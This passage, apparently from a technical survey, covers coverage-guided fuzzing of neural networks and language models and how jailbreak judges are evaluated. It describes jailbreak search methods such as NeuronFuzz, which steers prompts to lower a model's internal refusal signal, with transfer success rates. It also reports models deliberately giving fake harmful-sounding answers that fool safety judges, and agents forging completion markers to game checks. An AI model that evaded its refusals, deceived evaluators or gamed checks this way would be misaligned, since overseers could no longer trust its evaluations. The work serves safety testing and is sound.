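Changing a neural network's input changes its activations, but the computer carries out practically the same instructions. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that the software may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which stay the same from one input to the next. AFL would therefore save the first picture it gave to an image classifier and almost none of the later ones. With a language model, a longer prompt makes some loops run more often, so AFL's hit counts would mostly sort prompts by length.

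Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code in most of the real systems they tested.

Even in ordinary programs, coverage can miss faults that depend on particular values, such as the libwebp overflow. In a neural network, this limitation applies to nearly every fault, because training changes only the values.

### Counting units instead of lines

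Pei and colleagues therefore counted units. A unit counts as covered if at least one test input drives its activation above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of units that are covered:

```
NC(T) = |{ n in N : f(n, x) > t for some x in T }| / |N|
```

Here N is the set of units, T is the set of test inputs, f(n, x) is the activation of unit n on input x, and t is the threshold. Take a network with four units, a threshold of 0.5 and three inputs:

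| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Input 1 pushes A and C above the threshold, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Input 2 adds B and raises coverage to 75%. Input 3 is the only one that activates A, B and C together, but each has been above the threshold before. Coverage stays at 75%, so a fuzzer that follows this measure would discard the input.

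The example Pei and colleagues use to motivate neuron coverage has the same problem. They imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one unit that responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown activates both, and the network might classify it as a car. Random tests would seldom include a clown. But an ordinary face already covers the nose unit and a red car covers the red unit, so adding the clown would not increase neuron coverage.

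### DeepXplore: letting models check each other

Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, uses a differential oracle. It gives the same input to several networks trained for the same task and compares their outputs. If one self-driving model steers left while the others steer right, for example, one of them is probably wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle.

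The search differs from AFL's. A network is a smooth enough function that the tester can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change any output or activation. DeepXplore starts from an ordinary image on which the models agree and changes it step by step in the direction that does two things:

- It raises one model's confidence in the original label and lowers another's.
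- It activates more units.

Pei and colleagues argue that the tool needs both goals, because high coverage alone may not produce many errors and a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same underlying fault. The user can also limit the changes, for example by allowing the image only to become lighter or darker.

DeepXplore was tested on 15 models with a total of 132,057 units, using five datasets that included road scenes, handwritten digits and malicious files. It found thousands of disagreements between models, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left, but steered into the guard rail when the same picture was made slightly darker. Retraining on the generated inputs improved a model's accuracy by up to 3%.

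DeepXplore's inputs also reached 34.4% more neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. This is weaker evidence, because DeepXplore maximises neuron coverage as part of its objective.

The oracle doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. Two image classifiers disagree when they return different labels, but two chatbots nearly always word their answers differently, so a judge would first have to decide whether the answers differ in any way that matters.

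### TensorFuzz: distance as novelty

Odena and Goodfellow kept AFL's loop almost unchanged. Their fuzzer picks an input from a pool, favouring recent additions, and changes it slightly, either by adding random noise to an image or by inserting, deleting or replacing one character of a text. Then it runs the network and, like AFL, decides separately whether to keep the input and whether to report it.

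TensorFuzz decides whether an input is new by treating its activations as the coordinates of a point. It finds the nearest point from earlier inputs and keeps the new input if the distance exceeds a set threshold, L. With the four units above, Input 2 lies about 0.73 from Input 1. Input 3 lies 0.76 from Input 1 and 0.60 from Input 2. If L is 0.5, the fuzzer keeps all three, including the one that neuron coverage ignored. If L is 0.7, it discards Input 3.

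L therefore determines which inputs count as new. If it is close to zero, the fuzzer saves nearly every input and the pool gives no guidance, as would happen if AFL saved every new path. If it is very large, the fuzzer saves almost nothing. AFL needs no such threshold for jumps because a program either makes a jump or doesn't. Odena and Goodfellow also had to choose which activations to track. They often got good results from tracking the last layer or the one before it, and they describe the choice as a matter for "empirical tuning".

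They wanted a measure that would be hard to exhaust and on which new coverage would lead to further progress. The nested checks in the "bad!" example provide that progress step by step. Distance from earlier inputs does not, because an input can be far from all the others without being any closer to a failure.

TensorFuzz's simplest oracle checks whether a network produces a NaN ("not a number"), the special value a computer returns for invalid operations such as dividing zero by zero. A NaN is an error whatever the network is for, so it is as clear a sign of failure as a crash. Odena and Goodfellow trained a network to read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and confirmed that no image in the standard collection produced a NaN. The fuzzer quickly found inputs that did, from several random starting points. Odena and Goodfellow had planted the weakness by using a badly written formula for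 the training error, so the experiment shows that the method can find such faults but not how common they are.

They also fuzzed for disagreement between a network and a quantized copy, which stores numbers less precisely, and for unwanted output from a language model that writes one character at a time. The quantized copy is a convenient second program for differential testing because its developers want it to behave exactly like the original.

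### Finer measures and their critics

Odena and Goodfellow cite a 2018 result by Sun and colleagues as a reason for replacing neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues reached close to 100% neuron coverage of a digit-recognition network with 25 random images of handwritten digits. If a fuzzer's starting inputs cover everything, no later input can increase coverage.

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) made the measure finer in several ways:

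- K-multisection neuron coverage takes the range of values that each unit had on the training data, divides it into k sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. This resembles AFL's hit-count buckets.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push units above or below that range.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above the range.
- Top-k measures record which units are the most active in their layer.

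Other researchers soon built fuzzers that used these measures. *RobOT* (2021) describes one, DeepHunter, which picks seeds at random and uses DeepGauge's criteria to guide the search.

The best-known objection came from Harel-Canada and colleagues in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They deliberately raised coverage by adding a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded activating more units, then examined the resulting test inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer errors found, less natural inputs and predictions skewed towards particular classes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a coverage-guided fuzzer also raises coverage deliberately and relies on that to expose errors.

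Researchers later tried to address these criticisms with criteria that measure more than one unit at a time. NLC, from 2023, measures how the units in a layer vary together over a whole set of inputs. Causality-aware coverage, also from 2023, counts the connections through which the tests show one unit influencing another. A separate line of work, surprise coverage, measures how much a test input's activations differ from those on the training data.

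Several of these measures are hard to use on large language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activations for 8,000 queries, by their estimate 0.0002% of the training data. They ruled out every measure that needs each unit's range over all the training data and kept only five of those they compared, including plain neuron coverage, the top-k measures, and versions of TensorFuzz's measure and NLC.

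### BERT, T5 and Llama-2 under test

In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues applied seven coverage criteria to language models and gave detailed results for three: BERT (2018), T5 (2019) and Llama-2 (2023). The largest has 7 billion parameters. The results were similar at all three sizes, but none of the models is close to those that companies were selling in 2026.

Plain neuron coverage reached its ceiling almost at once. These are the values for 5,000 ordinary test sentences that the models had classified correctly:

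| Threshold | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |

A higher threshold leaves room for coverage to increase, but the tester has to choose it, and nothing in the network makes 0.75 the value at which a unit's activation becomes worth recording.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether coverage responds to errors. They made two altered copies of the 5,000 sentences. In one, small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same. In the other, standard attack tools made the same kind of changes until the answer flipped. In their example, the model's answer about a pair of questions stays the same when "How" is misspelled as "Htow", but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" makes the model call the two questions equivalent. They added each copy to the original sentences and compared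 the increase in coverage.

The erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless noise, averaged over the criteria and model types (the body of the paper gives 0.28%). For Llama-2's model type, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 21.8 points with the noise and 22.6 with the errors. Many of the differences were statistically reliable but tiny. NLC often fell when sentences were added, because inputs close to the average reduce the variance that it measures. The results of a modified version, which skips inputs that would lower the score, depended on the order of the sentences.

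Ren and colleagues count this result against the criteria, and they are right to if coverage is meant to pick out errors. But AFL's coverage doesn't pick out errors either. The picture in a rare colour format was added to the pool without crashing anything. Coverage helps a fuzzer only if inputs with new behaviour make better parents for later inputs, and comparing finished sets of inputs can't test that.

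Their fourth experiment does test it. They took 1,000 sentences as seeds and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Like AFL, the guided fuzzer kept its queue separate from crashes. It reported any input that changed the model's answer, and if an input raised coverage without changing the answer, it queued that input for further changes.

| Guidance | Inputs that changed the answer, out of 10,000 | Time in seconds |
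|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 inputs, a gain that chance could easily produce. It starts near its ceiling, so it could hardly do better. The three criteria together added 456 inputs, a gain of 4.56 percentage points according to the abstract, though the introduction gives 3.35%. On translation and summarising, guidance also degraded the output more than random changes did. A standard score of overlap with a reference text fell by 10.65% with guidance and 7.11% with random changes.

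This is a real gain, but much smaller than AFL's over blind fuzzing on GNU patch, although Zalewski measured coverage and Ren and colleagues counted errors. Part of the gain may not come from coverage. The random version, as they describe it, changes only the original sentences. The guided version also changes sentences it has already altered, so its later inputs contain several edits and are more likely to confuse the model. A random version that kept the same number of altered sentences for further changes would separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated edits. Without a running time for the random version, we also can't tell whether it would have caught up if it had run as long as the guided one.

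The criteria did better at measuring how varied a set of tests is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different sentences with sets built by making many slightly altered copies of a small sample of those sentences. The criteria ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, and in 44 of 56 by a count that includes translation and summarising. The researchers also compared sentences from one class with an equally large set from two classes, and the criteria ranked these correctly in 30 of 33 cases. The failures came mostly from NLC and from low thresholds, where every set had nearly full coverage. A tester with more sentences than can be labelled could therefore use coverage to choose a balanced subset.

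The errors were wrong labels and worse translations after small edits, not jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues leave to future work attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take over the model.

### Measuring only what concerns safety

Zhou and colleagues did look at jailbreaks, with more encouraging results. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat four kinds of query: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model refuses, and the same requests with an attack added. In an early layer, the refused requests and the attacks fell into one group, but by a late layer they had separated. The paraphrases stayed with the ordinary questions throughout. A detector built on coverage measurements distinguished jailbreak queries from normal ones with an average accuracy of 93.61%.

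The two studies are compatible. Jailbreak queries differ from ordinary ones in subject and often in form, so they produce different activations, whereas a sentence with a harmless misspelling is nearly identical to one with a harmful misspelling. Activations are hard to use as a signal because they reflect everything about a text, including its topic, length and style, and only a small part of that is relevant to whether the model will refuse.

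Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to isolate that part. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activations in its middle layers. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. For any new prompt x, the strength of direction j is

```
f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − m)
```

where h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, m is the average over the 100 harmful prompts and v_j is the direction. Their simplest measure is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt activates beyond a threshold. It is neuron coverage with directions in place of units. Five more measures cover degrees of strength, pairs of directions that are active together, and clusters of similar prompts. Wei and colleagues call the directions safety concepts, although the method doesn't ensure that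 any of them matches an idea that a person could name.

They compared these measures with ordinary neuron-level ones on three 7-billion-parameter models. Plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was already 99 to 100% before they added anything. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised the average of the five neuron-level measures by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another. RACC's average rose by 0.76% on the first benchmark.

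Their tables also show a neuron-level measure failing in the opposite way from saturation. On Qwen-2.5, the number of distinct patterns of the most active units rose by exactly 25% whether they added harmful, paraphrased, harmless or jailbreak prompts, and it didn't change when they swapped one kind for another. Apparently every prompt produced a new pattern, so the measure was only a count of prompts.

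RACC's measures increase more modestly when successful jailbreaks are added. On the first benchmark, its six measures rose by an average of about 7.7%, compared with about 5.8% for the same number of plain harmful prompts.

Wei and colleagues require that harmless prompts add no coverage. This suits their purpose of judging sets of test prompts and selecting good ones from a larger collection. A fuzzer might work better if harmless prompts could add coverage, because most of the files that AFL usefully mutates are harmless. Because 100 prompts define the measure, it can also give little credit for a kind of harm that nobody thought to include, like the grids in Rainbow Teaming.

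*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage in units that are easier to interpret. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any text. People can often describe what a feature responds to. The paper defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that a collection of texts activates. It proves that this measure is exact and that clustering the raw activations gives only an approximation. However, the measure is exact because the paper defines coverage by those same features. The paper aims to generate varied data, and it leaves open whether new features would lead a fuzzer to failures.

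### NeuronFuzz: a score for getting closer

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal from inside the model to a working jailbreak fuzzer. It addresses a weakness of success-only feedback, which treats all refused prompts alike even though one may have left the model's refusal mechanism untouched while another almost disabled it.

The tool that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026 relies on a small set of units whose activations consistently differ between harmful and harmless requests. To avoid units that merely respond to the style of jailbreak templates, they insert both kinds of request into the same templates before comparing activations. A simple classifier combines the activations of the chosen units into a safety alarm score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the model's activations resemble those for a harmful request.

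The score is available once the model has read the prompt, before it starts answering. The fuzzer can therefore rank candidates without generating answers, which usually takes much more computation than reading the prompt. It keeps the templates that lower the alarm and modifies them further.

Across five open models, the tool found jailbreaks for 76 to 100% of cases, up to 48 percentage points more than the methods Xu and colleagues compared it with. A large gain is plausible because, as the "bad!" example shows, the score gives credit for partial success.

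Xu and colleagues say that coverage-guided fuzzing inspired their design, but the score does a different job from coverage. Suppose a fuzzer has one refused template with an alarm score of 0.6, and two new ones arrive:

- Template A scores 0.5 and produces nearly the same activations as the old one.
- Template B scores 0.9 but produces activations unlike anything the fuzzer has seen.

A coverage rule such as TensorFuzz's would keep B and discard A. NeuronFuzz ranks A higher because it scores prompts by how close they are to success, so two prompts that weaken the refusal in completely different ways rank equally if their scores match. This is a directed search, like that of ordinary fuzzing tools that steer towards a chosen part of the code. It suits a tester who already knows what failure to look for, but it cannot detect new and strange behaviour unrelated to recognising harmful requests.

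The score can also be misleading. It estimates whether the model has registered a request as harmful, and a prompt that garbles the request might make the model less likely to register the harm yet still not produce a dangerous answer, so a judge still has to read the final answers.

Like every method in this line of work, NeuronFuzz needs the model's parameters, or at least access to its activations. Developers have that access for their own models and may grant it to an outside auditor. Others can run it on open models, and Xu and colleagues tested how well the resulting templates worked, unchanged, on other models. The average success rate was 69.6% on other open models and 44.1% on six commercial ones. If an attack counted as successful when any of the five best templates worked, the rates were 92.6% and 60.0%.

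## Judges: how a jailbreak fuzzer decides that it has succeeded

Even NeuronFuzz needs a judge for the model's final answers. The judge has to interpret text, whereas AFL can rely on a status number that means the same thing for every program.

### What counts as success

Many answers to jailbreak prompts fall between a refusal and a full answer. Yu and colleagues sort answers into four kinds, from full refusal to full compliance. The four kinds are enough to classify many of them, but a model can also comply with a request without giving any useful help.

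*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model adopts the voice of a gleeful villain and says that the request sounds fun, but provides no information. Two older judges scored this as a complete jailbreak. Souly and colleagues also examined a paper that had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. That paper illustrated the attack with the opening of an answer that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read whole answers, they found mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Shen and colleagues describe a cruder case of the same problem, in which models only repeat themselves once their chat template is removed.

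Instructions that sound right but wouldn't work are harder to classify, and two careful teams can give them opposite labels, because the label depends on what the tester wants to know. A wrong answer is still a failure if the tester is checking whether training has taught the model to refuse, but it may be no use to an attacker. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, took the first view and told people to label an answer harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the code in it wouldn't run. Souly and colleagues instead scored how useful the answer was.

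### Kinds of judge

Researchers measure every other judge against people, but people are slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500, or about $1.84 per answer, to have five people rate each of 1,361 answers. At that price, labelling the 50,000 answers from one version of GPTFuzzer in the Llama-2 ablation would cost about $92,000. People also disagree, though *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three experts who labelled 100 answers, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority vote 88% of the time, the best of six automatic judges.

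Automatic judges are mostly of four kinds:

- A list of refusal phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". If an answer contains none of them, it counts as a success.
- A moderation filter, which a company built to detect toxic text in general.
- A classifier, which is a small model that researchers train on answers people have already labelled.
- A general language model that receives the question, the answer and a written rubric.

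Yu and colleagues compared all four. They put their 100 questions into the 77 human-written templates, sent the resulting 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT and labelled the answers by hand. They used the answers to 80 of the questions to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than a chatbot. Then they tested every judge on the 1,540 answers to the other 20 questions.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes caught | False alarms among failures | Time for 1,540 answers |
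|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT with a rubric | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Trained classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

The moderation filter missed most successes, probably in part because a plan for a crime need not contain toxic words. Yu and colleagues point out that advice to assemble a skilled team and plan carefully is harmless in most conversations, but not if the user asked how to commit a robbery.

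This test favours the trained classifier. The same people labelled its training and test data, and both sets came from the same model and the same 77 templates, with only the questions differing. When GPTFuzzer runs, the classifier reads answers to new templates, and those answers often come from a different model.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges on more varied material, with answers from four models to 17 kinds of jailbreak. One of the nine was their own StrongREJECT judge, in which a language model says whether the answer refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, and the judge rescales it to a number between 0 and 1. The final score is

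```
score = (1 - refused) * (specific + convincing) / 2
```

where `refused` is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The villain's answer scores 0, because it is neither specific nor convincing. An answer with ratings of 3 and 4 gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. This table gives seven of the judges. Bias is the average amount by which the judge's score exceeds the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

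| Judge | Bias | Average error | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the answer refuses | +0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| PAIR's rubric | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small classifier | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
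| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

In the last column, 1 means that the judge ranks the jailbreak methods in the same order as people do, and a negative number means that it tends to reverse the order. Using the refusal-phrase judge to choose between methods was therefore worse than choosing at random. It gave high scores to attacks that made the model produce nonsense.

The same kind of judge made the opposite mistake in Yu and colleagues' test, where it missed two thirds of the successes, probably because ChatGPT often gave the forbidden content along with an apology or a warning that matched the list. Souly and colleagues' set contained more answers that were neither refusals nor useful. So whether a judge overcounts or undercounts successes can depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge.

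Cost has become less of an obstacle since 2023. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their questions and score the answers with a small commercial model in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar.

### When true successes are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, most of the successes a judge reports can be false if true successes are rare. Suppose Yu and colleagues' classifier reads 10,000 answers, of which 100 are real jailbreaks. It would flag 94 of those, along with 2.7% of the 9,900 failures, or about 267. Only 94 of its 361 reports, or 26%, would be real.

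| True successes among the answers | Real successes flagged, per 10,000 answers | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 271 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 268 | 26% |
| 10 in 100 | 941 | 244 | 79% |
| 50 in 100 | 4,706 | 136 | 97% |

The published accuracy figures imply that about 35% of the answers in the test set were true successes, so roughly 95% of the successes the classifier reported there were real. An attack on a model that resists well is closer to the second row, as with Llama-2, where the human-written templates succeeded about 1% of the time.

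The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 2.7% on a new model, but in at least one case it evidently didn't. When GPTFuzzer started from all 77 templates and attacked the hardest questions on Llama-2 one at a time, it stopped at the first answer its classifier marked as a success, after 178 queries on average. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, it would have stopped after about 37 queries on average even if Llama-2 had refused every time. The true rate for those answers must have been much lower, presumably because Llama-2's refusals are blunt and easy to recognise. The rate could be higher than 2.7% for a model that refuses more politely or stays in character while refusing. Testers can find out only by having people label some of that model's answers.

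A crash oracle avoids the problem because its false-alarm rate is close to zero.

### Searching finds the judge's mistakes

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of answers a fuzzer collects. If each harmless answer has an independent 2.7% chance of being wrongly marked harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50% after 25 answers and 94% after 100. A fuzzer that stops at the first answer marked harmful could report jailbreaks for half the questions within 25 queries each without obtaining one harmful answer.

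The bigger problem is that a judge's mistakes are correlated, because some templates repeatedly produce answers that it misjudges. Suppose a rewritten template gets the model to play an enthusiastic hacker without giving any real instructions, and the judge wrongly counts 30 of 100 answers as successes. GPTFuzzer gives the template a reward of 0.30, adds it to the pool and favours it in later rounds. Rewrites of it will tend to keep the enthusiasm, so the judge will misjudge many of their answers too, and its false-alarm rate will rise during the search.

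AFL largely avoids this because it doesn't generate new inputs from the crashes it reports, so a false report only wastes some of a developer's time. GPTFuzzer, however, can mutate each false success to produce new prompts.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, includes one with human judges. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, and the judges watched short video clips and picked the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to help the judges perceive depth.

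### Judges on unfamiliar answers

HarmBench's classifier did well in Souly and colleagues' comparison, and later studies tested it on other answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran it on the 596 answers its developers had used to validate it, each labeled by three people. It agreed with the majority label 90% of the time. It caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

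Gao also gave a short rubric to three small general-purpose models. Of the answers they flagged, 81 to 94% were harmful, but they caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. He didn't tune the rubric, so a better one might help, and he left larger commercial models for later. Adding harmless text around a harmful answer also reversed 57 to 100% of the small models' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's.

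He recommends correcting a published success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its reports that are real. With HarmBench's classifier, a reported 90% would become 75%. This is simple, but it's right only if the share of true successes is the same as in the labelled set, as the base-rate table shows. A better correction uses the false-alarm rate f and the share of successes caught, c:

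```
true rate = (reported rate - f) / (c - f)
```

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. With f = 0.16 and c = 0.974, a reported success rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 91%, and a reported 20% to about 5%. Multiplying the reported rates by precision instead gives 75% and 17%, which are about 16 points too low and 12 points too high. The correction that uses f and c is better, but it still depends on both rates staying the same for the new answers.

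Schwinn and colleagues tested whether such rates carry over. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The small StrongREJECT classifier scored every answer, and people labelled 6,642 answers that it had called harmful. The researchers compared four other judges with these labels on a subset in which half the answers for each combination of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

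HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to undisguised requests, and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, did no better when the researchers varied its threshold. The four judges averaged 57% accuracy (a figure caption gives 53%). Combining them didn't fix this, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

The study's title overstates the result, because its sample left out everything that the StrongREJECT classifier had already called harmless, including the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output and that judges classify well. People labelled only the remaining answers, which judges have trouble classifying. The drop from 90% to around 57% is therefore partly due to a harder sample. But the harder sample is the relevant one for anyone reading a fuzzer's results, because those results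 consist entirely of answers that a judge has flagged.

The labels also give reason to doubt the StrongREJECT classifier. Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but print the percentages the wrong way round, as 78% and 22%. They also say that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, people judged only about 22% of the answers the classifier had flagged to be harmful, although its average error was just 0.08 in its developers' own test.

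Searching most clearly affected Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of all the attacks before correction and the lowest after. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the rate using the judge's precision measured on the attack's own answers, which avoids the problem with Gao's method. They suggest collecting several flagged answers per question instead of stopping at the first.

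They also followed several attacks as the searches progressed. People didn't rate the answers as consistently more harmful over time, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. This pattern is more likely if the searches were picking up noise than if they were getting steadily better at fooling a judge.

### Whether the answer is any use

Souly and colleagues also explained inflated success rates by proposing that a jailbreak can make the model less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful questions anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse.

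Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without any judge of harmfulness. They used questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them. One way was to instruct or train the model not to discuss the subject. Another was to reword a sum so that it counted bombs, which sets off a model's ordinary safety training. They controlled for the odd wording with a second version about unicorns and other fantasy themes. Then they jailbroke the model and checked its answers:

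```
jailbreak tax = (accuracy before - accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before
```

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Before safety training was added, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. PAIR, the method in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt, had a tax of 91%, so the jailbroken model got about 8% of its answers right. A judge that looked for refusals would have counted all the answers as successes, including the wrong ones. Part of the loss may come from PAIR rewriting the problem, and Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version that was told not to change the question.

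The loss of accuracy varied widely and had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example conversations, caused almost no loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and its extension TAP got answers to over 99% of the bomb-themed problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

That last finding doesn't hold for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest attack, which got past Anthropic's filters over 90% of the time, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

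The choice of attacks probably explains some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the text, so the tax is higher for weak models that can't decode the question than for stronger models that can. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the measured tax. Losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning than on questions of recall, averaging 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a few of the jailbreaks on a longer task with tools, the average loss was 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on the kind of work an attacker would want done.

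If the tax keeps shrinking, more of the answers that aren't refusals will be useful, and judges that detect only willingness will be wrong less often. But a capable model can also give a wrong answer on purpose. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) that some models, when a harmful request forces them to give up either honesty or helpfulness, prefer an answer that sounds harmful but is deliberately useless. In one example, a model explains how to make chemicals that don't exist.

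Panfilov and colleagues then told more than 80 models to write such fakes and tested them on eight judges, including one that used GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, to apply StrongREJECT's rubric. The fakes could fool every judge, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. People without the right expertise can't check a chemical recipe either.

The experiments don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, because the first gave each model a list of strategies to choose from and the second ordered it to fake. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never chose to fake in the first experiment. A fuzzer looking for jailbreaks would still tend to collect any fakes that exist, since judges are worst at rejecting this kind of harmless answer.

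The bomb-themed sums helped here too, because a program can check whether a model's answer is wrong. Panfilov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to detect dishonesty, and on the larger models these separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones. The same classifiers marked the fake harmful answers as dishonest. Like NeuronFuzz, this method needs access to the model's internals.

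### Failures that a program can check

Some model failures leave evidence that a program can check without judging what a text means. Such evidence is close to what a crash provides in software fuzzing.

A leaked secret is the simplest success to detect. The tester puts a long random string in the model's private instructions, tells the model not to reveal it, and searches every answer for it. The string has no legitimate reason to appear in an answer, just as a program has no legitimate reason to access a redzone in AddressSanitizer, so a match is almost certainly a real leak. The check can still miss a leak, for example if the model spells the string backwards or describes it.

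For agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files or send messages, the most useful check is whether the agent took a forbidden action. If an agent may write only to colleagues, a message to an outside address in its log is a failure, whatever the message contains. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes automated attacks on such agents in which the judge looks at the agent's recorded actions and the state of its environment afterwards. The final score uses the attacks that the search found, unchanged, with one attempt per new case, which also limits how much an attack can gain from repeated tries.

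Rules for actions can be wrong too, but people can check them more easily. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents long data-processing tasks and uses rules to detect cheating, such as forging a marker that says a step is complete. The researchers read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were borderline false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder without using what it saw. They found no cheating in the unflagged runs, but with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain some. A new trick that no rule describes would also go undetected.

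The third case is questions with known answers, which the jailbreak tax relies on. They show whether an attack gets past a refusal and leaves the model able to reason, but because they are harmless stand-ins, they don't show whether the model would answer the dangerous question correctly.

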